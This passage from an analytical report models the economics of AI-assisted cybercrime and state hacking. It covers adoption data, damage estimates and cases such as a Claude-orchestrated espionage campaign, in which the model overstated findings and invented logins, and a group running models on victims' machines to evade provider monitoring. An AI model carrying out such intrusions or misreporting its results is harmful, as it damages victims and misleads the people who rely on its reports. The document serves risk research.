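| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 35% (Verizon) | Mostly talk and office work |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 31% (Verizon) | Spam, bots and some romance scams; little in hacking |
| April–June 2026 | 15% in data-only cases (Coveware) | A planned zero-day campaign; fast password theft |
| July–September 2026 | Just over 20% (Coveware) | JADEPUFFER, ARTEX and the 3AM attack |

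AI adoption rose after payment rates fell, as the satisficing rule predicts. But payment rates had been falling for at least a year before AI had much of a role in break-ins, and AI use rose fastest in a quarter when the payment rate may have gone up slightly. Satisficers could have reacted late, or wanted to change earlier but found no tool good enough. Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, which fits the maximising rule better. The data cover only four periods and come from two very different payment series, so they can't show which rule criminals follow.

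The spam websites in the Cambridge study are the clearest example of criminals reacting to lower income. From 2024, their owners complained that traffic was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google had begun to put AI summaries above its results. They used language models to produce more pages and make up for earning less on each. But discussion of automated articles had peaked soon after ChatGPT came out, before most of those complaints. Some owners had evidently adopted AI because it was cheap, and falling income then gave the others a reason to follow.

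Lower income led romance scammers to change their methods, but not always towards more automation. Some used AI to talk to more victims at once. Others found that people had grown suspicious of automated messages or had turned to chatbots for company, so they went back to having fewer, more personal conversations, supported by AI images and voices.

Newcomers complicate both rules because they have no old method to abandon. FulcrumSec appeared in autumn 2025 and was using AI on stolen data within months. Someone who begins with ARTEX doesn't have to retrain staff or give up a working business. AI could therefore spread through new criminals while established groups hardly change, and a forecaster who watched only the large ransomware brands would miss it.

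A fairer test would compare groups whose income fell with groups whose income held steady. Akira, for example, had lost most of its ransom income by the first half of 2026, so under the satisficing rule it should have begun to experiment with AI sooner than a group with steady income. Companies that investigate Akira's attacks could look for the kind of timing evidence that Bitdefender found.

### Scorecard

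The predictions in the table come from the earlier sections, and the outcomes cover events up to early December 2026. Some predictions were easy to make because criminals had already begun to do what the model implied.

| Capability | What the profit model predicted | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam sites and social-media bots | Early adoption, since volume matters most when there is no work per victim | Regular use by 2025, with falling income per page | Strong |
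| Tailored phishing | Early adoption for fraud against ordinary people | Common use for research and writing; few measurements of mass tailored campaigns | Moderate |
| Romance-scam conversations | Adoption, with more victims pursued | Some adoption, and some return to human contact | Moderate; forums only |
| Phone scams with AI voices | Adoption, if laboratory results hold up | Some voice cloning in romance scams; otherwise mostly speculation on forums | Weak |
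| Reading stolen data | Adoption, even if the effect on payments is small | Several extortion groups seem to do it | Moderate for use, weak for profit |
| Finding new flaws | Little gain for extortionists, more for thefts that need no negotiation | One planned mass attack, which Google may have stopped | Strong for the case, weak for a trend |
| Breaking into networks | More newcomers, little extra income for established groups | Rapid spread of ARTEX from August | Strong for spread, weak for who uses it and what they earn |
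| Work after the break-in | The largest fall in the break-even payment, so adoption once agents are reliable | A part-automated attack on schools, and an extortion attack with no usable key | Weak |
| Negotiation | AI for small victims, humans for large ones | AI-written legal threats and messages | Weak |
| Theft from smart contracts | Early adoption, then a levelling off | Successful tests; thefts by people whose tools are unknown | Very weak |

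In 2026, criminals seem to have adopted AI fastest for breaking into networks. This is awkward for the profit model, which treats access as plentiful and predicts that AI that provides more of it will add little to experienced criminals' income. By the standard set at the start, widespread criminal use of a capability that eased no limiting step would count against the forecast.

Part of the explanation is that ARTEX does more than gain access. It also works inside the network and copies data out, which are tasks that take time many groups are short of. Its users also include spies, and probably beginners who had trouble getting in.

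Cost explains more, because a free tool doesn't need to be much better than the old method to be worth trying. Suppose a group spends two working days testing one, at $100 an hour, plus $50 on computing, which is about what AISI's quickest successful test run cost. The trial costs $1,650, and a 0.5% rise in the example group's profit would repay it. Heavy use of such a tool is therefore only weak evidence that it raises income by much. But it does suggest that the forecast's third and fourth statements are too strict, because criminals will also adopt a capability that eases no bottleneck if trying it costs almost nothing.

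Many of the 1,600 panels seen in early November could belong to criminals who tried ARTEX once and went back to buying access. Chainalysis tracks payments to access sellers, which would help distinguish trials from adoption. If established groups have switched to using agents to break in, access sellers' total income should fall in 2026 even if ransom payments hold steady. If only newcomers have taken up the agents, that income may stay the same, or rise if some newcomers sell the access they gain.

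## From profits to damage: putting numbers on the forecast

Estimating harm requires more than forecasting which attacks criminals will adopt. Victims lose much more than criminals gain, because an organisation has to investigate an attack, rebuild its systems and pay lawyers whether or not it pays a ransom, and a botched attack can destroy data even if it earns nothing.

The invented extortion example shows how far profit and damage can differ. Suppose each organisation the group gets into spends $300,000 on recovery, another invented figure.

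| Case | Victims | Group's profit | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | $305,000 | $6.8 million |
| Payment rate falls from 20% to 10% | 20 | $25,000 | $6.4 million |
| Labour falls by 90% and the group makes 10,000 attempts | 200 | $5.3 million | $68 million |
| The same, but the software loses the keys and nobody pays | 200 | −$300,000 | $60 million |

Halving the payment rate cuts the group's profit by 92% but its victims' losses by only 6%. The last row resembles 200 repetitions of JADEPUFFER, whose agent never saved the decryption key. A group that kept losing money would eventually give up, so profit still affects how long the damage continues.

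Something similar may have happened in 2025, when criminals claimed 50% more victims but ransom income hardly changed. Some of the claims were false, but if even half of the increase was real, damage grew faster than income.

### How much victims lose for each pound that criminals take

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the 2025 edition of the UK government's annual survey on cyberattacks, which covered 2,180 businesses. Among those that suffered a real consequence, such as stolen money or lost files, the worst incident of the year cost £8,260 on average, of which £3,110 was a direct cost. If criminals had received all of the direct cost, victims would have lost about £2.70 for every £1 criminals took. The true ratio is probably higher, because the survey's categories don't match criminals' income exactly and its direct costs probably include some bills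 for outside help.

The ratio depends on the crime. For extortion it is

losses per dollar of ransom = 1 + D / (r × m)

where D is the average victim's recovery cost, r the payment rate and m the typical payment. In the example it is 8.5, and it rises to 16 if the payment rate falls to 10%. Multiplying criminals' income by a fixed number would therefore understate the damage in years when more victims refuse to pay. For spam the ratio must be enormous, since spammers earn little while everyone else has to pay for filters.

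### Why estimates of total damage differ so much

Lukosiute and her co-authors at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, wanted to know how much AI would have to increase cybercrime before the extra damage reached the limits that some AI companies have set for themselves. They needed a figure for current damage, so they collected 27 estimates, seven taken directly from their sources and 20 worked out from other people's data. Published figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

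In principle, an analyst can estimate total damage by multiplying the average loss for each type of crime by the number of potential victims and the share who are attacked, then adding up the results. But most methods cover only some crimes, most victims never report the crime, and incident databases contain mainly severe cases. Security companies also have an incentive to publish high estimates, because large numbers bring them publicity.

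| Method | Yearly damage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, scaled up to the world | $70–630 billion | Depends on a guess about how many victims report |
| RAND's model 1 (2018) | $799 billion | Measures what attacks could destroy, using about 50 Dutch companies |
| RAND's model 2 | $10.1 trillion | Treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields |
| RAND's model 3 | $22.5 trillion | Applies the losses from about 900 serious incidents to whole industries |

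Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Multiplying this by 10, assuming only one victim in ten reports, and by 3.8, the ratio of the world's economy to that of the United States, gives worldwide losses of $631 billion. If nine victims in ten reported, the estimate would be about $70 billion. The largest estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, equals about 22% of the world's yearly output. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that RAND was estimating what was at stake and did not intend its models to measure actual losses.

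They settled on about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in direct and recovery costs for businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion spent on defence. The business figure comes from the British survey:

| Step | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, averaged over all businesses | 43% attacked × 16% harmed × £8,260 | $726 each |
| All incidents in the year | 3 | $2,180 each |
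| British businesses with employees | 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Public sector included | 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
| The whole world | 32 | $176 billion |

Most of the uncertainty comes from multiplying the cost of the worst incident by 3. The survey asked only about the cost of that incident, and attacked businesses reported about 20 attacks a year on average. If only the worst incident cost anything, the world total would be about $59 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose 3 because they think a few incidents cause most of the damage. Another source of uncertainty is that the survey collected cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so one very large employer could change the average considerably.

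The estimate of individuals' losses is no more certain. It comes from a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles of about 10,000 American adults, covering six kinds of online crime. Losses averaged $49 a person, and nearly four-fifths of that came from bank and card fraud reported by about 1% of respondents, or roughly 100 people. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that the six crimes made up 30% of total losses, which gives a world estimate of about $200 billion. Using the 14% share they give for 2024 raises the estimate to about $440 billion.

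The estimated damage has a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, with a central figure of $500 billion. At the central figure, AI would have to increase damage by 20% to add $100 billion, by 2% to add $10 billion, and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. Adding $100 billion would take a 10% increase at the top of the range and a doubling at the bottom. For comparison, OpenAI's safety framework refers to harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a Californian law uses a figure of $1 billion.

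Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that a 20% increase would be undetectable in figures this uncertain. The total would also rise if companies bought more protection because they feared AI, even if the protection worked and fewer of them were harmed. The study leaves out lost business, stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and psychological harm, so the true cost of cybercrime is higher than the total.

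The roughly $820 million in ransoms traced in 2025 is less than 0.2% of the $500 billion total. Even if victims lost 16 times as much as criminals collected, ransomware would account for under 3%. The best data for a profit model therefore cover only a small part of cybercrime, and most of the money is in fraud.

### How SaferAI models risk

Murray and colleagues, whose experts disagreed about whether AI could raise ransoms, were trying to estimate damage from the bottom up. They wrote nine scenarios and calculated the yearly harm from each as

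harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They worked out a baseline without useful AI, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The last column shows the result for the best models of October 2025.

| Attacker | Scenario | Estimated harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Redirecting a company's invoice payments by phishing | Higher, by the most |
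| One to three people | Stealing data with bought logins, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three people | Collecting logins to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| Leading state agency | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
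| Leading state agency | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| Top state agency | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

To estimate the baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, for example, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide. They assumed that 200 were groups of about ten people, that 40% of those attacked firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

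For the chance of success, they broke the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Leaving out steps that almost always work, the baseline is:

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Running the attacker's software | 50% | 30% |
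| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Reaching other computers | 65% | 14% |
| Locking the data | 80% | 11% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 3% |

Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore lock the data of about 220 firms a year and collect about 65 ransoms. Murray and colleagues assume a typical ransom of $100,000, which brings the total to about $6.5 million a year. They add recovery costs separately.

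To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers measured its ability with two public tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers arranged the tasks in order of difficulty and linked each factor in the model to one of the tests. An expert then judged, for example, how often attackers would get into a network if they had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

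Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors for each of five tasks, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again. The researchers turned the answers into probability distributions and ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values.

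The process took so much of the experts' time that they covered only this one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five imaginary specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### What the SaferAI results show

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Estimated harm rose well above the October 2025 level with a hypothetical AI that solved every task in both tests. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025. If AISI's May 2026 trend held, the length of hacking task a model can finish would have grown about eightfold by December.

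The two falls may not mean much. The simulated specialists said that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The simulation calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the most likely number of attackers is 10, a range of 1 to 40 gives an average of 13.5, and a range of 5 to 15 gives an average of 10. Estimated harm would fall by about a quarter even though the most likely number of attackers had not changed.

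The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the money lost, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. But only the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, while their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these gaps made the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm more than ten times the simulated experts' in some cases.

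The experts therefore disagreed most about the factors that hacking tests measure least. A model's score on a set of puzzles is some guide to whether it can break into a network, but a poor guide to how many people will take up ransomware or how often they will attack.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. Their method assumes that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards and that defenders don't respond. Neither test covers persuasion or negotiation. The method is still useful because it lets people see which number they disagree about, which a single figure for total damage would hide.

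### A price index for attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest measuring what attacks cost to carry out instead of the harm they cause. They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a basket of typical purchases. Their index would track a basket of typical attacks to show how much cheaper AI makes them.

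They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. For each kind, they used incident records and interviews with experts to find the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise. They would then test AI models on those stages and compare the results with people's, recording how long the work took, how often it succeeded, how much skill the user needed and how easily the model could repeat it on other targets. Finally, they would combine these results into a score for the model's effect on attackers' costs.

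In a trial, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, and only one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was then helping attackers work faster and more widely, without giving them new abilities. The model dates from early 2025 and is far weaker than those of late 2026, so the method has more lasting value than the score.

An index like this depends on how much weight each stage gets. In the invented example, the group spends $250 on getting into each victim's network and $10,000 on the work that follows. If AI made entry 90% cheaper, the cost of the attack would fall by 2%, compared with 88% if AI made the later work 90% cheaper. Large gains on tests of how well a model finds and exploits flaws could therefore barely move the index.

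Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" for a stage that is hard for the attacker, but that stage does not always limit income. Finding a zero-day can take months of expert work, but most extortion groups never need one. A profit model would give little weight to a difficult stage that criminals can avoid.

Criminals also change methods when prices change. An index based on last year's attacks would understate the fall in their costs if they had moved to a method that AI had made almost free. Consumer price indexes have a similar problem because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket, which would reduce the problem, but only after criminals had moved. Forecasting the move would require estimating what each method earns as well as what it costs.

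### Where a profit model could replace a guess

A profit model can test whether the numbers in a risk model are consistent. In the SaferAI baseline, an attempt has about a 3% chance of producing a $100,000 ransom, and the owner of the software takes 20%, so each attempt earns the group about $2,600 on average. Murray and colleagues mention pay of about $30,000 a year for a Russian specialist and a few thousand dollars a month for tools. If tools cost $5,000 a month, a ten-person group needs $360,000 a year to cover them and match what its members could earn elsewhere. That would take about 137 attempts.

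The baseline of 200 attempts passes this test, with an income of about $524,000. The low estimate of 75 attempts fails because each member would make less than $20,000 before expenses. Most members would leave unless ransoms were larger or they had no better job available. A risk model with a profit check would give little weight to such values, which would narrow the range of the factors experts disagree on most.

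AI could greatly increase the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimated that an average attempt takes about five person-days, and that a ten-person group with six people working on attacks could make about 150 a year. They raised this to 200 after considering other evidence. But the number of attempts was not the main source of extra harm in any of the nine scenarios. Some human experts doubted that groups would want to risk attacking much more often, and the simulated experts raised similar objections.

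A profit model can quantify that objection. If a group treats arrest as a $5 million loss, as assumed earlier, the risk of arrest would have to reach nearly 0.5% per break-in before another attempt stopped being worthwhile, even if AI did all the work. At 0.1%, the group would still make a profit of about $2,100 per attempt. AI agents could increase the number of attempts several times over if a lack of people limits the group, but they would have much less effect if fear of arrest does.

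Estimating how many attackers will enter requires a further assumption about competition: new groups should keep joining until a typical group's income falls to what its members could earn elsewhere. Suppose the ten groups in the baseline collect all the ransom money available, about $5.2 million after the software owners' share, and AI lets three people do the work of ten. The cost of running a group would fall from $360,000 to $150,000 a year, and the same income could support 35 groups instead of 14. If each group still made 200 attempts, they would lock the data of about 760 firms a year, compared with about 220 in the baseline. Criminals would collect no more money in total, but more than three times as many firms would have to rebuild their systems.

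This is an upper estimate, because not everyone who could make money from ransomware can get into the business. Experts in the SaferAI study said the hardest barrier was becoming an affiliate, and mentioned that LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A newcomer without a known brand would also find it harder to persuade victims to pay.

Each factor needs data that is hard to get:

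| Factor | Basis of the SaferAI baseline | What a profit model would need | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | A chain of assumed shares | Income per group, running costs, members' other prospects | Police, courts, blockchain tracers |
| Attempts per attacker | Estimated working time, known successes | Hours spent on each attempt, including failures; rate of arrest | Response firms, leaked chats |
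| Chance of success | Experts and incident reports | Counts of failed and blocked attempts | Security companies |
| Harm per success | Ransom and recovery surveys | Recovery costs, including those of victims who refuse to pay | Insurers |

The number of ransomware brands is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues cite a rise from 68 active groups in 2023 to 95 in 2024, an increase of 40%, while the ransom payments in US bank reports fell by about a third. That fall in income should have driven groups out, on a simple view of entry. However, after police broke up LockBit's operation in early 2024, its affiliates could have carried on under new names, so the number of people in the business might not have changed. Tracing payments to individual affiliates would give a better count, because an affiliate who changes brands may keep using the same digital wallets.

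For fraud, the price of labour could be a useful signal. Criminals hold trafficked people in compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, and force them to run online scams. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that 370,000 to 500,000 people worldwide are forced to work this way. They reason that a compound's boss would not release a worker for less than the worker would bring in, so ransom demands give a rough measure of that income. This method puts the compounds' yearly income at $0.7 billion to $35 billion. An estimate based on the monthly quotas that survivors describe is $111 billion to $300 billion, which is probably much too high because workers don't necessarily meet their quotas. Lukosiute and colleagues think the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

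The estimates are too rough to show a change in total income, but a change in the price of a worker's release might be visible. If AI could run the scams without people, bosses would probably demand less for a release and stop recruiting. If AI made each worker more productive, they would probably demand more, and trafficking could increase. Aid groups and journalists already record what survivors' families had to pay, so researchers could collect these prices over time without new access to criminals.

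## Attackers who do not work for profit

In the profit equation, an extortionist earns r × m × k from the average victim (payment rate × payment × share kept). An attacker who wants secrets, damage or attention doesn't need anyone to pay. If V is what a successful break-in is worth to such an attacker, the equation becomes

value = N × [s × (V − h) − c] − F

and attacking another target is worthwhile when V is greater than c/s + h. With the invented costs used throughout, that is $10,250. The criminal group needed a payment of $73,200 to cover the same costs, because on average it kept only 14 cents for each dollar of the price. Refusing to pay has no effect on the non-profit attacker, and neither does a crackdown on laundering.

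Losing money also matters less to these attackers. A criminal group has to earn back what it spends, while a government agency tries to get as much as it can from its budget. The example group spent $255,000 to get into 20 organisations. If AI cut labour by 90%, an agency with the same budget could get into 164.

| Group | What replaces the payment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| States that spy or sabotage | Secrets, or damage to an opponent | Skilled staff, fear of exposure and retaliation |
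| States that steal | Money, but for a government | Rich targets, laundering |
| Ideological attackers | Publicity for a cause | Skill and funds |
| Status seekers | Admiration from other hackers | Skill, and sometimes arrest |

Nobody trades V on a market, so giving it a dollar value is only a way to compare choices.

### The spying campaign that ran on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using its model Claude to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one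 database theft, the agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes.

Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that one person using the system could do the work of about ten, the same 90% cut in labour as in the invented example. But Klein said that building the system was the hardest part and took a great deal of human work, so the group had replaced most of the labour on each victim (h) with a large fixed cost (F). A criminal gang would have to pay that cost out of its own profits, while a state agency can pay it from a budget. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Uren (2025) thought the campaign looked more like a research project than a regular intelligence operation.

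The agents also sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Extortionists use AI to sort stolen data too, but they gain only if the victim then pays more, whereas a spy has what they wanted once the data is sorted. The profit model therefore understates how useful this capability is to a state.

Claude's mistakes probably harm a spy more than a thief. It often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data, including logins that did not work, so people had to check every result. A thief finds out at once that a login is useless, but a false report about a foreign government can mislead its readers for much longer.

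Anthropic has an interest in how people see this case, since it sells Claude and recommends AI for defence. It could see only what happened on its own service, and it named no victims, so outsiders can't check much. Several security researchers were sceptical. One objection was that the group relied on publicly available tools, which defenders should find easy to detect. Uren replied that the new part was the system that coordinated the tools. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, is more cautious than Anthropic and calls the group's link to China "likely".

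### What Google has seen state groups do

At the start of 2026, most state hackers used AI much as criminals did. According to CyberScoop, nearly all the state groups in Google's February report treated Gemini as one tool among many. One North Korean group asked it for technical help several days a week. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that Google had not yet seen any state group gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

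Google's September report covered more ambitious projects. Townsend lists a Chinese group that was trying to automate both breaking into networks and the work that follows. Other groups still used AI for routine tasks. The Chinese group Basin Castle researched important targets and translated its messages to them, and the Iranian group Calanque Ion looked up email addresses.

A third Chinese group, UNC6508, has spied for years on medical, academic and military research institutions in North America. *Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that the group installed open models in cloud accounts it had broken into and ran them on the victims' computers. The victims therefore paid for the computing, but the group probably benefited more from the secrecy, because no AI company could watch its requests or close its account.

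In November Google described a Chinese-linked group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Otto reports that Google also saw free attack frameworks in use against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Google did not say who was behind that activity. An aerospace organisation could be attacked for its secrets or for a ransom, so the choice of target doesn't show the motive.

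The most careful group on record seems to have used AI to develop its tools but not inside its victims' networks. Bitdefender calls the group SilkParasite and has medium confidence that it is linked to China. The group spied on governments in Central Asia with seven families of remote-access software, five of them previously undocumented. Leftover test code suggested that AI had helped to write them. Uren (2026) calls this the first persuasive evidence of a competent spy group making AI part of its normal work in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*.

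When a security company publishes a description of a spy group's software, defenders everywhere can look for it, and the group has to build new tools. Uren expects SilkParasite to recover relatively quickly from Bitdefender's report because it can write replacements with AI. Exposure therefore sets the group back less, which matters a great deal to an attacker whose main worry is being caught. This gain is not obvious from the number of organisations SilkParasite broke into.

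### Does AI add little for states?

Carlini and colleagues limited their 2025 paper to criminals partly because they thought the models of the time were unlikely to help governments much. They wrote that states attempting sophisticated attacks "already have all the resource they could need", and that the models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

The point about the models' skill is out of date. By December 2026 a publicly available model could break into AISI's hardest simulated network, and Google believes criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit by May. A state's best hackers may still be better than any model, but the gap is much smaller than it was in early 2025.

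The point about resources was probably true only of a few agencies attacking a few targets. Most intelligence services want to read far more than their staff can collect. The group Anthropic caught put a lot of effort into a system that let one person do the work of ten, which suggests it didn't have all the staff it needed.

Carlini and colleagues' main argument also fits states better than they acknowledged. They distinguish attackers who go deep, spending great effort on one valuable target, from attackers who go wide across many targets, and they expect language models to let criminals do both. The Claude campaign did both for a government, working through about 30 organisations separately.

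Other evidence from 2026 suggests that states benefit from AI. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found state-aligned groups using AI in more stages of their attacks in the first half of the year. In September, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said people could assume that every attacker was using AI and that their operations had benefited, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Both companies sell security, and "benefited" could mean as little as faster translation.

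A narrower version of the claim still holds. No public case shows AI getting a state into a target that its people could not have reached by other means. In this forecast's terms, states have gained uplift in volume and reach, but perhaps none in ability. The public record is a poor test of this, though, because it includes only attackers whom somebody noticed, and Anthropic noticed the group it reported partly because the activity was sustained and very fast. An agency that used AI to break quietly into one hard target would probably not appear in any report.

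Uren expects the gains from AI to differ between countries. Uren thinks fast but clumsy AI agents suit governments such as China's and North Korea's, which want data from many places and don't much mind being caught. An agency that wants to read one foreign leader's messages can't switch to another leader after a clumsy attempt, so Uren thinks Western agencies will use AI as an assistant for now.

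### States that steal for money

Of these attackers, North Korea's hackers come closest to the profit model. They steal cryptocurrency, and the FBI blames them for the theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025. North Korea has denied stealing cryptocurrency.

If 100 people had worked on that attack full-time for a year at $100 an hour, their labour would have cost $20 million, or about 0.3% of the takings. AI that did all of the work for free would therefore barely have increased the profit. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point on a $6.3 billion target would have been worth $63 million, about three times the labour cost. The profit model therefore predicts that North Korea will want AI that makes a difficult attack more likely to succeed, and will care little about its price.

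Two other terms differ from an ordinary gang's. People who work for their own government have little reason to fear arrest at home, so the expected cost of prison, which raised the example group's break-even payment by almost half, nearly disappears. Their helpers abroad still risk arrest. In November 2025 the US government announced guilty pleas from five people who had helped North Koreans get remote IT jobs under false identities, for instance by keeping company laptops in American homes. The share the thieves keep (k) is probably lower than a gang's, because investigators around the world watch the stolen coins. In the same announcement, the US government reported the seizure of more than $15 million in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen. But a state that kept only a tenth of $6.3 billion would still have $630 million.

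There is little public evidence on how these attackers use AI. Townsend reports that Midnight Neptune, a group linked to North Korea, has increasingly used AI at every stage of its cryptocurrency thefts. Google gives no figure for how much the group stole or how much of that depended on AI.

Motives can also differ within one team. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry and said that some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. It accused two of them of stealing data from an Iranian telecoms company in spring 2025. Uren points out that the Treasury offered no evidence and had an obvious reason to sow distrust. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who studies Iranian hackers, told Uren that hacking for personal gain was a recognisable pattern among some of them. If so, the profit equation might predict only part of a state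 group's behaviour.

### WannaCry and the leaked exploit

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locked their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

WannaCry failed as extortion. The attackers collected roughly $140,000, or about 70 cents per infected computer. Only a few hundred victims paid, partly because the program had no reliable way of telling who had paid, and word spread quickly that paying did not work. Britain's health department estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

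WannaCry spread so widely because it used an exploit called EternalBlue. Microsoft said the exploit was stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and an anonymous group published it in April. The NSA never had to earn back the cost of building EternalBlue because it valued the exploit for intelligence. Once the exploit was public, F fell to almost nothing for everybody else. Within weeks North Korea used it in an attack that locked hospital computers, and Russia used it in June.

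Criminals also used EternalBlue to install cryptominers. The $300,000 exploit in the earlier cryptomining example needed 15,000 infections to break even, but a free exploit like EternalBlue is profitable from the first. These profits shrank as owners gradually installed the fix Microsoft had released in March 2017, just as income shrinks in the model of Allodi and colleagues.

A forecaster who watches only criminals' budgets would therefore miss one way that their costs fall. States pay for tools that no gang could justify buying, and some of those tools later reach criminals. AI could speed up the exchange of tools between states and criminals in both directions. The frameworks that Google saw used against the aerospace organisation are open-source, so spies and extortionists can both use improvements to them, whoever pays for the work. Anthropic warns that other groups could quickly copy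 the approach used in the 2025 campaign because it relied on common tools.

### NotPetya, which only looked like ransomware

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, another program began locking computers, mostly in Ukraine, and displaying a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Researchers named it NotPetya because it resembled existing ransomware called Petya. Victims could not recover their data by paying, because the code it displayed for them to send to the attackers was random and nobody could have used it to work out a decryption key. The United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

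NotPetya collected about $10,000 in ransoms. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, much of it at multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

A forecaster using a profit model would have misread this attack at every stage. Beforehand, the forecaster would have used the equation to rule it out, since the payment rate was bound to fall to zero as soon as victims learned that paying was useless. During the attack, the forecaster would have counted it as ransomware because of the ransom note. Afterwards, the forecaster might have concluded that the group was incompetent and would give up. The forecaster would also have greatly underestimated the damage, which was about a million times the ransoms paid. In the extortion example, victims lost between $8.50 and $16 for every dollar of ransom, and at that ratio $10,000 of ransoms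 implies at most $160,000 of damage.

Attackers tried the same trick again in software that Microsoft found on Ukrainian computers in January 2022. It displayed a ransom note but had no way to restore the data.

An attacker who puts far more effort into breaking in than into collecting payment may not be working for profit. NotPetya's creators put expert work into spreading it and almost none into collecting money, relying on one bitcoin address and one email account, which the email provider soon closed. An extortionist who could build such a program would have had every reason to build a working payment system. JADEPUFFER, the AI agent that discarded its own decryption key in 2026, also left victims with nothing to buy, but that attack took little effort throughout, which fits a careless criminal better than a saboteur. This comparison will become less reliable as AI makes skilled work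 easier, because a sophisticated attack will no longer be a sign of great effort.

### Attacks carried out for publicity

Carlini and colleagues mention an early ideological attack from 1996, in which hackers changed the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". This kind of attack costs little, and the attackers gain more when more people hear about it.

A recent example is Cyber Av3ngers, which presents itself online as an activist group, posting screenshots, taunts and warnings of future attacks. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that DomainTools, a security company, considers the group the publicity arm of a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In late 2023 the group mostly broke into industrial equipment to display an ideological message. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks say that between February 2025 and August 2026 it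 moved on to a methodical campaign against several manufacturers' equipment at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain.

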